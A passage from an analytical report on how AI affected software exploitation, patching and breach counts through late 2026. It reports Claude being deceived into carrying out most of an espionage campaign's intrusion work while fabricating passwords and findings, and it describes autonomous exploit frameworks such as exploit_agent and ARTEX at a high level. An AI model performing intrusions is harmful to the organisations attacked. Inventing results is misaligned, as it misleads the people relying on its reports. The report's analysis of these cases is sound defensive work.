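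Delays also build up before a patch exists, while vulnerability reports wait for maintainers to check them. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that the number of people who can check these reports hardly grows, regardless of demand.

### CISA's three-day deadline

Under CISA's directive BOD 26-04, US federal civilian agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days. According to Garrity, the deadline depends on whether there is evidence of exploitation, whether attackers can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and whether the affected system is exposed to the public. Shaffer and Voicu explain that agencies use a decision tree to work through such questions instead of sorting flaws by severity score.

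Depot would meet every criterion. Criminals were already using the flaw, a simple program could attack one server after another, a successful attack let strangers run their own commands, and the servers had to be on the internet to work. But no deadline applied to the clinics, because they are not a federal agency.

Defenders could gain a lot by choosing the right flaws to patch. Shaffer and Voicu cite earlier research in which organisations fixed between 6.6% and 27.1% of their open flaws each month. Attackers use only about 1% of published flaws, so even the slowest of those organisations had the capacity to fix the ones that mattered, if it had known which they were. Some defenders do guess correctly, since they patched 12% of instances before CISA listed the flaw, down from 17% a year earlier.

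A rule that relies on evidence of exploitation can't protect the first victims, because the evidence comes from attacks on them. The official list may also lag behind the evidence. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against its decoy systems, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61 when Garrity wrote. A three-day deadline is also ambitious for organisations that typically still have most instances unfixed after seven days, though it is more realistic for a few flaws than for all of them.

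### How much does a faster exploit add?

This illustration assumes that half of the remaining unpatched systems get the fix every 43 days, so the share still unpatched after t days is 0.5^(t/43). The 43 days comes from Verizon's median, which measures something slightly different, so the results are not a forecast. The table shows the share of Depot's customers still exposed when attacks begin, and how two improvements change that share.

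| Attacks begin | Half patch every 43 days | Half patch every 21.5 days | Half update automatically within a day, others as in the 43-day case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 120 | 14% | 2% | 7% |
| Day 80 | 28% | 8% | 14% |
| Day 5 | 92% | 85% | 46% |
| Day 1 | 98% | 97% | 49% |

If attackers are ready on day 80 instead of day 120, about 520 more of the 4,000 customers are still vulnerable. Being ready on day 5 instead of day 80 adds nearly 2,600. Going from day 5 to day 1 adds only about 250, because few customers have patched by day 5. In this example, AI that cuts exploit writing from five days to one therefore matters much less than AI that cuts it from 80 days to five.

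Halving the patching delay helps much less when attacks begin early. If attacks begin on day 80, it cuts the number of systems still unpatched by nearly three quarters, but if they begin on day 5, the reduction is only 8%.

That comparison slightly understates the benefit of faster patching, because it covers only the day attacks begin, and attackers usually continue after that. Starting from day 5, the average customer is exposed for another 57 days at the original patching pace and 26 at the faster one. Halving the delay therefore more than halves the total exposure, and it protects most of the customers whom attackers have not reached in the first week. It helps little if attackers have an automated exploit and can try all 4,000 servers in an afternoon.

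Real patching starts faster than the illustration assumes, then stalls. In the Qualys records, about 65% of instances were still open after a week and 35% after 28 days, compared with 89% and 64% in the illustration. About 9% of instances, or 47 million, were unlikely to be fixed any time soon. Attackers who start on day 7 instead of day 28 therefore find nearly twice as many open systems, and those who start on the first day find about 50% more than on day 7. Moving the start of attacks from day 7 to the first day matters more than the illustration suggests, while moving it from day 120 to day 80 matters less, because many of the systems still open by then belong to owners who aren't going to patch them.

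Even this curve is probably too optimistic for the dental clinics. It covers organisations that pay for a scanner to find flaws, and the sources differ on whether the curve measures time from when the scanner detects a flaw or from when CISA lists it. Either date can be well after the patch came out.

### Automatic updates and AI-written fixes

As the last column of the table shows, giving half the customers automatic updates would do far more against a fast attacker than halving everyone's delay. Against a slow attacker, halving everyone's delay would do more, because customers without automatic updates would otherwise be as slow as before. Web browsers already install most of their own updates, and deSouza recommends that organisations set up internet-facing systems to do the same wherever possible.

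The evidence that this would work for servers is mostly indirect. The share of instances closed in the first week barely changed between 2022 and 2025 despite better tools and more pressure from regulators, which suggests that further efforts of the same kind will not help much. Abbasi draws that conclusion and calls for patching at machine speed, but does not compare organisations that automate patching with those that don't. Qualys would also profit if its customers followed this advice.

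Automatic updates are risky because a bad one reaches everybody at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. An attacker who gets into a supplier's systems could also send out malicious code as an update. deSouza acknowledges a conflict between installing new versions of code libraries immediately and keeping versions that an organisation knows and trusts. Vendors can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few customers first and checking for problems before updating the rest. However, the remaining customers are still exposed while they wait, and a delay of a day or two is considerably more dangerous if attackers need an hour to exploit a flaw rather than a week.

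AI-written fixes can shorten an earlier stage, the time between a vendor learning of a flaw and releasing the patch. In the earlier example, Harrow took 41 days to release its patch, which left customers 33 days to install it before an open-weight model could find the same flaw. If AI had helped Harrow finish in ten days, customers would have had 64 days. At the patching pace assumed in the table, the share of customers still unpatched when that model arrived would fall from 59% to 36%.

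Maintainers could use the help, since by November they were known to have patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Google says it has been using an AI tool called CodeMender to find and fix flaws, but deSouza gives no figures for how many of its fixes were correct or how much time they saved. A wrong fix can be worse than none, as with the harmful change to curl that Anthropic's scanner recommended.

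Faster fixing could also create more work for customers. If vendors release three times as many patches and each needs separate testing and its own maintenance window, the patching delay will grow. Vendors can avoid much of this by bundling many fixes into one update, as Mozilla did with Firefox 150.

Faster patching and automatic updates can't help while attackers are using a flaw that has no patch. For those cases, deSouza advises organisations to agree in advance on temporary measures, such as cutting off public access to a system or isolating it from the rest of the network. The clinics could have taken such measures with Depot on the day of Harrow's notice, but they would have had to send X-rays some other way until the technician had a free weekend.

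## What have attackers been seen doing with AI?

Attackers have mostly used AI to apply familiar methods faster and to more victims at once. As of early December 2026, only one public case involves a previously unknown flaw that AI probably found, and Google may have stopped that attack before it began. But AI's share of the work has grown quickly. In the most automated attack known in 2025, people still approved every important step. By November 2026, Google had found a system that wrote and launched exploits without human supervision.

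### Claude and about 30 espionage targets

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude to try to break into technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. People chose the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then mapped the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value.

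People decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use the stolen passwords, and what data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving approval. If those times are typical, one person could oversee roughly 25 attacks at once.

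The evidence that AI took part is stronger here than in the later cases because the attackers used Anthropic's own service, which kept records of their activity. At the busiest times, Claude carried out several operations per second, far too many for a person to direct one by one. But Anthropic sees only what passes through Claude, so its estimate may miss work that people did elsewhere. Anthropic blames a group sponsored by the Chinese state but has not published its evidence.

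Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group relied mainly on standard security tools that anyone can get, and Anthropic does not describe any new flaw in widely used software.

### A zero-day that AI probably found

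Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes criminals who planned to attack many organisations at once through a popular open-source program for managing computers. They had a zero-day that let someone with a valid password skip the second login check, such as a code sent to a phone. Google told the vendor, which it thinks may have prevented the attack, and there are no known victims.

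Google has "high confidence" that AI helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it does not think the attackers used its own model, Gemini. It inferred AI's role from the script, which was full of explanatory comments, looked like a textbook example and included a made-up severity score that an attacker has no use for.

These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked for the code. Google notes that the flaw came from a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, a kind of error that older automated tools usually miss. That makes it plausible that AI found the flaw, but people find such flaws too.

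Google also saw hackers linked to North Korea send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known CVEs and check exploits for them. Google considers work on that scale impractical without AI.

### From patch to attack without a person

In September 2026 Google's researchers had still not seen attackers use a fully automated system against real targets. The closest case was a criminal who used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours, as CyberInsider reported. Two months later the researchers had found a fully automated system, which they call exploit_agent. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, explains that the system watches for patches to popular web software, works out which flaw each patch fixes, writes an exploit and launches it. In the invented example, a criminal group took a week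 to do the same to Depot by hand.

Google found exploit_agent and data stolen from victims on a server that the operators had left exposed. This is much stronger evidence than coding style, because investigators could examine the system itself. It is less clear which victims the system broke into, because the server also held scripts for guessing passwords, and the operators may have got some of the data without an exploit.

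The claim that no human took part also applies only to the intrusions. Somebody built the system and connected it to several AI models, and the victim data suggest the operators were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google describes the operators as Russian-speaking because of Russian-language comments in the code, and has not named a group or state (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

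Many AI-written exploits still fail. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the 21 October patches for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them.

In late August, attackers were using two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, as zero-days. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers had used language models to write working exploits. Three days later, a campaign began that hit hundreds of organisations, and the monitoring firm GreyNoise believes the attackers' exploits also came from language models. In one case the intruders had administrator rights over the whole network within minutes, according to Riley. If PaperCut's customers patched at the pace in the Qualys records, at least 65% of the affected machines were still unpatched when the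 campaign started.

### The autumn 2026 wave

On 3 November Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents over the coming months. Experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws that vendors were finding (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

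AI-assisted attacks can increase while total exploitation stays level if attackers are using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. Also, many of the recent attacks do not exploit a software flaw.

The NCSC links the rise to "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI models through an attack. Their makers intended them for authorised security testing, but attackers run them cheaply using open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

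**Switzerland.** In late November the Swiss cybersecurity agency confirmed the country's first five attacks by AI agents, four of which succeeded. Three of the five were against operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity, water and telecoms suppliers, and two of those three succeeded without causing major disruption. *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports these figures. It also notes that the agency's first notice, two days earlier, had described every known attack as successful, but nobody has explained the change.

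The four-out-of-five success rate is probably far too high, because it comes from victims who came forward voluntarily, and an organisation is more likely to notice and report an attack that worked. Attackers' true success rate per target is probably much closer to that of the Claude model that scanned about 9,000 real targets during a test and got into one.

Italy's national incident response team has seen AI agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours. Its first-hand report is the clearest official account of AI increasing the number of victims hit at once.

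**The European Commission.** On 22 October the Commission detected an attack that disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission took several services offline as a precaution, so its response caused at least part of the disruption. The Commission found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff in general, though it notified some affected individuals, and it knew of no ransom demand.

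*European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the attackers had used AI tools. Only an unnamed official, speaking to POLITICO, identified the tool as an attack framework called ARTEX. The public does not know how much of the attack the tool carried out.

In mid-November the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using ARTEX. On 5 December it warned more broadly that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (*FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, Newsweek, 2026). Attackers can target an organisation without getting in, so the warnings don't show how many breaches occurred.

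ARTEX spread quickly even though its developer removed it from GitHub on 8 October. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that a security vendor counted 8,427 control pages, or consoles, visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. 90% of them first appeared after the removal. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal.

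The removal did not stop the spread, but it may not have caused the increase. At August's rate, it would have taken more than a year and a half for the 831 consoles seen before 8 October to appear, so growth had almost certainly begun already. The vendor's figure of 8,427 consoles is a count of internet addresses, so a console that moved to a new server is counted twice. Many of the consoles also belong to researchers and authorised testers, so the figure does not measure the number of attackers. Half of the consoles stayed reachable for eight days or less.

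### What AI supplied

AI can help attackers find new flaws, exploit known ones faster, go after more targets at once, and make up for a lack of skill. The table gives AI's main contribution in each case, as far as the evidence allows.

| Case | Main contribution of AI | Known result | Evidence of AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | More targets at once | A handful of about 30 targets breached | Anthropic's records of Claude's use |
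| Zero-day that Google reported in May 2026 | Probably a new flaw | No known victims | Style of the code |
| exploit_agent | Faster use of known flaws | Data stolen from victims | The system itself |
| PaperCut campaign | Faster use of known flaws | Hundreds of organisations hit | GreyNoise's judgement |
| Italian campaigns | More targets at once | Many systems breached within hours | First-hand observation by the national response team |
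| Swiss attacks | Unclear, probably speed and scale | Four of five succeeded | Confirmation by the Swiss agency |
| European Commission | Unclear | Staff services disrupted for over ten days | Confirmation by the Commission |
| Binance theft | Disputed | About $6.3 billion stolen | Binance's investigation |

Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost money in a theft in late October, and the FBI blamed North Korea (*FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, The Record, 2026). Futurism's November account of Binance's own investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

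That tool belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. On this view, the attackers misused a tool that Binance had installed, much as they might have misused an administrator's account, and AI did not make them more capable. The theft would then fit none of the four categories.

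It is hard to know whether the attackers would have found another way in without the tool. The classification greatly affects any estimate of what AI-assisted attacks cost, because a single $6.3 billion theft could exceed the losses from all the other cases combined.

None of the cases is known to involve mainly unskilled attackers. The espionage group was well resourced, Google describes the criminals with the zero-day as prominent, and nobody has publicly identified the attackers in Switzerland. Anthropic argued in 2025 that less experienced groups could now carry out large attacks, and the thousands of ARTEX consoles make that more plausible. But this is an inference from what the tools can do and how widely they have spread. Confirming it would require identifying the attackers and finding out what they could do before they had these tools.

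### Old weaknesses, many more attempts

The NCSC says that in the autumn attacks, "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". They include passwords and keys left in published code, badly configured systems, and services with a default login or no login. The NCSC adds that the tools give attackers only what a typical attacker could already get, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

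Most of these are mistakes in how an organisation set up its systems, so they have no CVE identifier and no patch. The autumn wave, at least as the NCSC describes it, therefore depended little on AI's ability to find new software flaws. It would probably have happened even if models such as Mythos Preview had never searched Firefox or curl for flaws, since the attackers needed only models that could direct ordinary tools cheaply and continuously.

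AI may still have increased the risk despite this finding, because the number of victims also depends on how many organisations attackers try. To use invented numbers, suppose that 5% of 100,000 small organisations have an easily found weakness. Attackers with time to try 2,000 of them will get into about 100. If AI lets them try 50,000, they will get into about 2,500 through the same old weaknesses. If half of the weak organisations then fix the problem, the number of victims halves in both cases, so the old advice works as well as before. But in this example, a weak organisation that ignores the advice is 25 times as likely to be breached when attackers use AI.

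Persistent checking also makes brief mistakes easier to find. If a technician leaves a server open for three days in a year, an attacker who checks on one random day has less than a 1% chance of finding it, while a program that checks every day will find it. The NCSC similarly says that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes.

This effect is limited because once attackers are trying every organisation, they find few new victims by working faster, and several groups may be breaking into the same ones. Some of this competition already exists. The operators of exploit_agent had a script to remove software that rival attackers had left on victims' websites.

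The current frameworks are also easy for a watching defender to detect because they make so many attempts so quickly, though the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier. According to the Italian bulletin, each action can look like normal traffic on its own, so defenders have to look at timing, volume and order. The high volume of attempts doesn't help an organisation with nobody watching, like the dental clinics. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

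The NCSC's finding covers only the attacks the agency knows about. Investigators may find it harder to tell that an intruder used a new flaw than a leaked password, so the agency would tend to miss cases that contradict its finding. Google's May report shows that at least one criminal group had a new flaw that AI probably helped to find. Still, if such flaws were behind a large share of the autumn attacks, investigators in several countries would probably have noticed by now.

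### Why the record is biased in both directions

Some biases make AI's role look larger than it is. Many of the reports come from companies that sell AI, security services or both, and these companies have more reason to publish a striking case than a dull one. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced the exploit_agent findings alongside the company's AI defence product. Anthropic ended its espionage report by arguing that defenders need models like Claude. This doesn't make the findings false, and Anthropic also admitted in its report that attackers had misused its product.

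Reports can also overstate AI's role. They may call an attack AI-assisted even if the attacker only asked a model to tidy up a script. Officials and victims have been looking for AI since the summer, so they may now classify attacks as AI-assisted that they would have recorded differently a year ago. Victims may also blame advanced AI because it is less embarrassing than admitting they left a default password in place.

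Other biases hide AI's role. A framework such as ARTEX runs on the attacker's server and leaves no copy on the victim's machine. An AI developer can see misuse of its own models but not of its competitors', and nobody can monitor an open-weight model that an attacker runs privately. A careful attacker can delete comments like those that revealed AI's role in the zero-day script in May. Google might never have found exploit_agent if its operators had secured their server. The best-documented cases therefore probably involve unusually careless attackers, and attackers may use AI in a new way well before the first known case.

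Failed attacks are the least documented, since few organisations investigate an attempt that did no harm. The public record therefore misses a lot of AI activity and overstates how often attacks succeed. These biases do not cancel out in any predictable way, and they may have changed during 2026 as people paid more attention. This makes the number of publicly confirmed AI attacks a poor guide to the trend. The evidence is better on what attackers can now do, because one well-documented case is enough to show that an attack is possible.

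## Have exploited flaws and breaches increased?

Attackers exploited more software flaws in 2026 than in 2025, but the number exploited grew much more slowly than the number published. Estimates of the increase in exploited flaws range from about 14% to 67% because the counts cover different flaws and different months. Breaches are harder to count, and there are no good worldwide figures for the autumn yet. In Japan, reports of unauthorised access came in about five times as fast in October as in September. None of these counts of flaws or breaches can separate AI's effect from that of other changes.

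### Four counts of exploited flaws

VulnCheck's list is the broadest. Garrity reports that VulnCheck added 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous half-year, while the number of published CVEs grew by 45%. VulnCheck added 884 flaws in all of 2025, so the total for the first half of 2026 was about 14% higher than for the first half of 2025. The list gained 2.7 exploited flaws for every 100 CVEs published in late 2023 and 1.4 in early 2026.

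Garrity also counted about 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication, almost the same as his counts of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. If this number had grown by 45%, as CVEs did, it would have been about 280. This count is a better measure than the headline total because it covers the same length of time for every flaw.

Google found a much larger increase, of about 67% in the monthly rate. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. The group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

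Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, splits Google's monthly average into zero-days, which rose from eight to 11, and n-days, which rose from about two and a half to seven. There were 22 zero-days in August. Without that month, zero-days averaged between nine and ten, so most of their increase came from a single month that may be a fluke.

The third count is the number of additions to CISA's list. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026), a newsletter from Cisco's security research unit Talos, reports that at the end of September additions were up 37% from a year earlier, while CVEs were up 105%. Additions had already grown by 30% between 2024 and 2025. If they had grown by 30% again, the total would have been only about 5% lower.

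Rapid7's count is the smallest and the most confusing. In August, Rapid7 (2026) announced in a heading that newly exploited vulnerabilities had "jumped from 8% to 40%", but a few lines later gave the increase as "by up to 40%". The heading can't mean that attackers exploited 40% of new severe flaws, because that would be about 3,400 flaws in the quarter and Rapid7 knew of about 40. The company counted 43 in the third quarter, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). Rapid7's quarterly totals therefore don't show the sharp rise that some headlines reported after the August announcement.

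| Source | What it counts | Period | Exploited flaws | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity | Additions to VulnCheck's list, whatever their age | January to June 2026 | 495 | Up 10% on the previous half-year |
| Greig | Flaws that Google knows attackers used | January to August 2026 | 141 | Up 67% on the 2025 monthly rate |
| Rosendahl | Additions to CISA's list | January to September 2026 | Not given | Up 37% on a year earlier |
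| Pogorelec | High and critical flaws newly exploited, by Rapid7's count | July to September 2026 | 43 | About level with the previous quarter |

The organisations disagree partly because they monitor different things. A third of VulnCheck's additions were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and two firms that specialise in WordPress security were the first to report 90 of the 495. Flaws in small website plugins make up a much smaller share of the lists that track attacks on companies and governments. If AI mainly helps attackers exploit the products that large organisations run, VulnCheck's total would partly hide the effect.

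Although their totals differ, VulnCheck's and Google's data both suggest that the growth was in flaws exploited soon after publication. In VulnCheck's data, the number of flaws that attackers first used between one and 31 days after publication rose from roughly 40 per half-year in 2025 to about 75 in early 2026. Its count of early exploitation stayed near 200 only because fewer flaws had evidence of use on or before the day of publication.

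Google's researchers say that attackers may find it easier to use AI to study patches and published exploit code than to look for new zero-days. That is a reasonable guess, and systems such as exploit_agent do work from patches and published exploit code. But Google does not show that AI caused the rise in n-days, and attackers hiring more people could also have caused it.

### After September

The attacks that the UK's cyber agency described began in September, so most of these counts stop too early to include many of them. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) has the latest count, with 324 additions to CISA's list by 27 November, 45% more than the 224 it gives for 2025. If the 224 runs to the same date and CISA added flaws at a steady pace in 2025, additions in October and November 2026 were about 80% higher than a year earlier. This estimate is rough, because it combines counts by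 two different people and CISA tends to add flaws in bursts, but it suggests that growth sped up in the autumn.

Microsoft's monthly updates, by contrast, show that zero-days did not multiply along with advisories. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers were already using three of September's flaws and one of October's when Microsoft released the patches. The exploited-flaw counts include only attacks Microsoft knew of at the time, not any that followed the patches.

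Attackers may also have changed the type of flaw they exploit. In Rapid7's third-quarter count, 34 of the 43 exploited flaws (79%) required neither a login nor any user action, compared with 62% in the second quarter. Such flaws suit automated attacks because attackers don't have to trick anyone. But each quarter had only about 40 flaws, so a difference of that size could easily be chance.

### Are flaws that AI finds more dangerous?

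Garrity checked 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery against VulnCheck's list and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. He compares this with the 1.4% rate for all flaws and concludes that AI-found flaws are not inherently more likely to be exploited. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

The two percentages also measure different things. The 1.4% comes from dividing all 495 newly exploited flaws, including very old ones, by the number of new CVEs. Judging by their ages, between 190 and 350 of the 495 were published in the same half-year, so attackers had exploited between 0.5% and 1% of the flaws published in that half-year. If most of the AI-found flaws were equally recent, attackers exploited them slightly more often than average.

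Exploited flaws and breaches might have increased because the flaws AI finds seem more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. Google rated half of the flaws it considered likely AI discoveries as allowing this, compared with 26% of the others. It attributes the difference largely to researchers pointing their AI agents at important software instead of scanning everything. Google rated 58% of the likely AI-found flaws as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. That leaves about 3% of each group above medium, so AI-assisted searching, as researchers practise it, does not produce a larger share of the most serious flaws.

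Attackers can quickly exploit one of these flaws when it is useful to them. An AI agent built by the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products without human direction. Google saw one group exploit it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups had done so by the end of the week.

Whatever the right percentage is, it provides little evidence about how much AI helps attackers. Researchers found Garrity's 1,061 flaws with AI and reported them so that vendors could fix them. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to credit AI, and a flaw that a person found isn't counted as an AI discovery even if AI writes the exploit for it. Google says that public data undercount AI discoveries, and calls the confirmed attacks on AI-discovered flaws an early indicator, not an established trend.

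### Verizon's 31%

People who say breaches through software flaws are rising usually cite Verizon's finding that 31% of breaches began that way, up from 20% a year earlier. The 31% is a share of about 20,000 breaches, a count that excludes those caused by mistakes or by insiders misusing their access. Of all the breaches in Verizon's report, about 28% began through software flaws.

Verizon also changed how it gathers cases. It took on more contributors and expanded its bulk collection of data on large extortion and espionage campaigns. In such campaigns, one exploit often hits many organisations, as happened with Oracle's business software in 2025, so more bulk collection could raise the share of breaches that start with a flaw. To see how much this could matter, suppose that Verizon would have gathered 12,000 breaches without these changes, and that 20% of them began with a flaw, as before.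 If the wider collection added another 8,000 and 47.5% of those began with a flaw, the total would be

(12,000 × 0.20 + 8,000 × 0.475) / 20,000 = 31%.

The added cases would then account for the whole rise. This split is hypothetical, and Verizon doesn't publish one. Verizon's margin of error for its breach data is less than one percentage point, but that covers only random sampling error, not changes in what Verizon samples.

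The rise is probably at least partly real, since patching got slower over the same period and the share had been climbing for several years. AI probably didn't cause much of it. The data end in October 2025, before the models that changed exploit writing came out, and CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blame the patching backlog more than AI.

The drop in the share of breaches that began with stolen passwords, from 22% to 13%, also looks larger than it was because Verizon now counts pretexting separately. In pretexting, an attacker uses a made-up story to persuade a victim to help. Without the change in counting, the figure would have been 16%. Stolen passwords played some part in 39% of breaches, counting every stage and not just the first.

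Citing Verizon's figures, Aldasoro and colleagues say that reported breaches jumped in 2025 and that a growing share are fully automated. The jump partly reflects Verizon's wider data collection. The automation claim seems to rest on a fall over several years in what Verizon calls the human element, meaning that someone on the victim's side unintentionally contributed to the breach, for instance by opening a malicious link. A breach without this element may still have had a human attacker doing everything by hand. The human element also rose slightly in the latest report, from 60% to 62% of breaches.

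### Japan's October

Japan's privacy regulator publishes the clearest count of breaches that extends into the autumn. Businesses reported 2,094 cases of unauthorised access to personal data between 1 April and 16 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). They reported 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. The 2026 cases included 961 from April to August, or about 190 a month, then 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October.

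| Period | Reports | Reports a day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

By the spring and summer, well before the autumn attacks, reports were arriving almost twice as fast as in the previous year. By early October, they were arriving about 15 times as fast as in the previous year. The true numbers are higher because the figures leave out banks and telecoms companies.

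A second count shows an increase that is very large for one month but well short of fivefold. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026) gives 193 reported incidents at Japanese companies in October, up 138% from about 81 in September. With totals this low, the count must use a much narrower definition than the regulator's.

Some of the surge in the regulator's figures could come from how reports are counted. Breaches are counted by the date they were reported, and several businesses may report the same breach if intruders got into a supplier they share. News of attacks also prompts companies to check their systems, and some will find intruders who had been there for months. These effects could account for a doubling, but they seem unlikely to explain a fivefold rise within weeks, so the number of breaches in Japan very probably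 rose sharply.

It is less certain that AI was responsible. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, and the timing fits the spread of attack frameworks such as ARTEX. But the regulator counts unauthorised access of any kind, so its totals don't show how the intruders got in or what tools they used. A single gang with a good exploit for a product popular in Japan could also cause a surge like this one.

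The number of American victims named on ransomware "leak sites", a rougher indicator, also rose, though not nearly as much. Ransomware groups publish these names to pressure victims. Rapid7 counted 881 American victims listed in the second quarter of 2026 and 1,112 in the third, an increase of 26%. The groups may exaggerate their lists, and victims who pay quickly often never appear.

### What insurers have paid for

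Insurance claims have an advantage over public reports because a company has to tell its insurer what happened in order to be paid. Resilience's *Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) covers the insurer's claims from January 2024 to June 2026, mostly from mid-size and large companies. In the first half of 2026, Resilience found no losses from attack routes specific to AI, such as tricking a company's AI system with hidden instructions or misusing its AI agents. It also found no claim that pointed to a fully automated attack or to a flaw discovered by a leading AI model.

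This does not show whether AI has cost insurers anything, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that AI has not done so yet. Resilience sorts losses by what failed at the victim, not by what the attacker used. If the group that attacked the dental clinics had used AI to write its Depot exploit in a day, Resilience would have filed the loss under known vulnerabilities, because a patch existed and the clinics had not installed it. If AI had written a convincing email to the receptionist, Resilience would have filed the loss under social engineering, its term for deceiving people.

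In one of Resilience's own cases, for example, the finance chief of a small financial firm joined an online meeting and heard what seemed to be the chief executive and a well-known lawyer discussing an urgent acquisition. AI had generated both voices. The finance chief wired money, but Resilience recovered all of it. AI was essential to the fraud, which Resilience discusses under social engineering. Resilience says AI's clearest effect on its insurance claims has been to make such deception more convincing.

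THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) finds the same pattern across research from August, with AI speeding up old attack methods rather than replacing them. An insurer that looks only for new methods would miss most of this acceleration.

In Resilience's report, social engineering accounted for 85.3% of losses in early 2026, up from 17.7% two years before. A share can rise because losses from other causes fell, so this increase alone doesn't show that AI-assisted fraud grew. Resilience also gives the number of claims per 100 policies, the percentage of claims that led to a loss and the average loss. Multiplying the three gives the total loss per 100 policies, which the table splits by cause.

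| Half-year | Loss per 100 policies | From social engineering | From known vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | $2.64 million | $0.47 million | $0.02 million |
| Late 2024 | $2.52 million | $1.04 million | $0.64 million |
| Early 2025 | $1.93 million | $0.90 million | $0.31 million |
| Late 2025 | $1.22 million | $0.92 million | $0.12 million |
| Early 2026 | $0.73 million | $0.63 million | $0.05 million |

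Losses from social engineering roughly doubled during 2024 and have since fallen, while total losses dropped by more than 70%. Social engineering's share of the total rose mainly because large losses through suppliers, which made up 81.5% of the total in early 2024, almost disappeared. Losses from known vulnerabilities have fallen by more than 90% since late 2024.

This insurer's customers lost less to cyberattacks in early 2026 than before, and much less through software flaws, which is evidence against a large increase in harm up to June. The latest loss figures will probably grow, because claims can take months or years to settle and some that have cost nothing so far will lead to payments. The totals also depend on a few very large cases. Extortion made up 5.8% of claims in early 2026 but 73% of losses, so a single bad month could reverse the trend.

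Flaws were the way in for 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data but caused only 7% of the losses in Resilience's. Verizon counts each breach once, whatever it cost, while Resilience adds up dollars. Resilience's customers also have to satisfy an insurer, so they probably patch better than most, and they are far larger than the dental clinics. Neither percentage is the chance that a given company will be breached through a flaw.

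### Why the counts lag and miss cases

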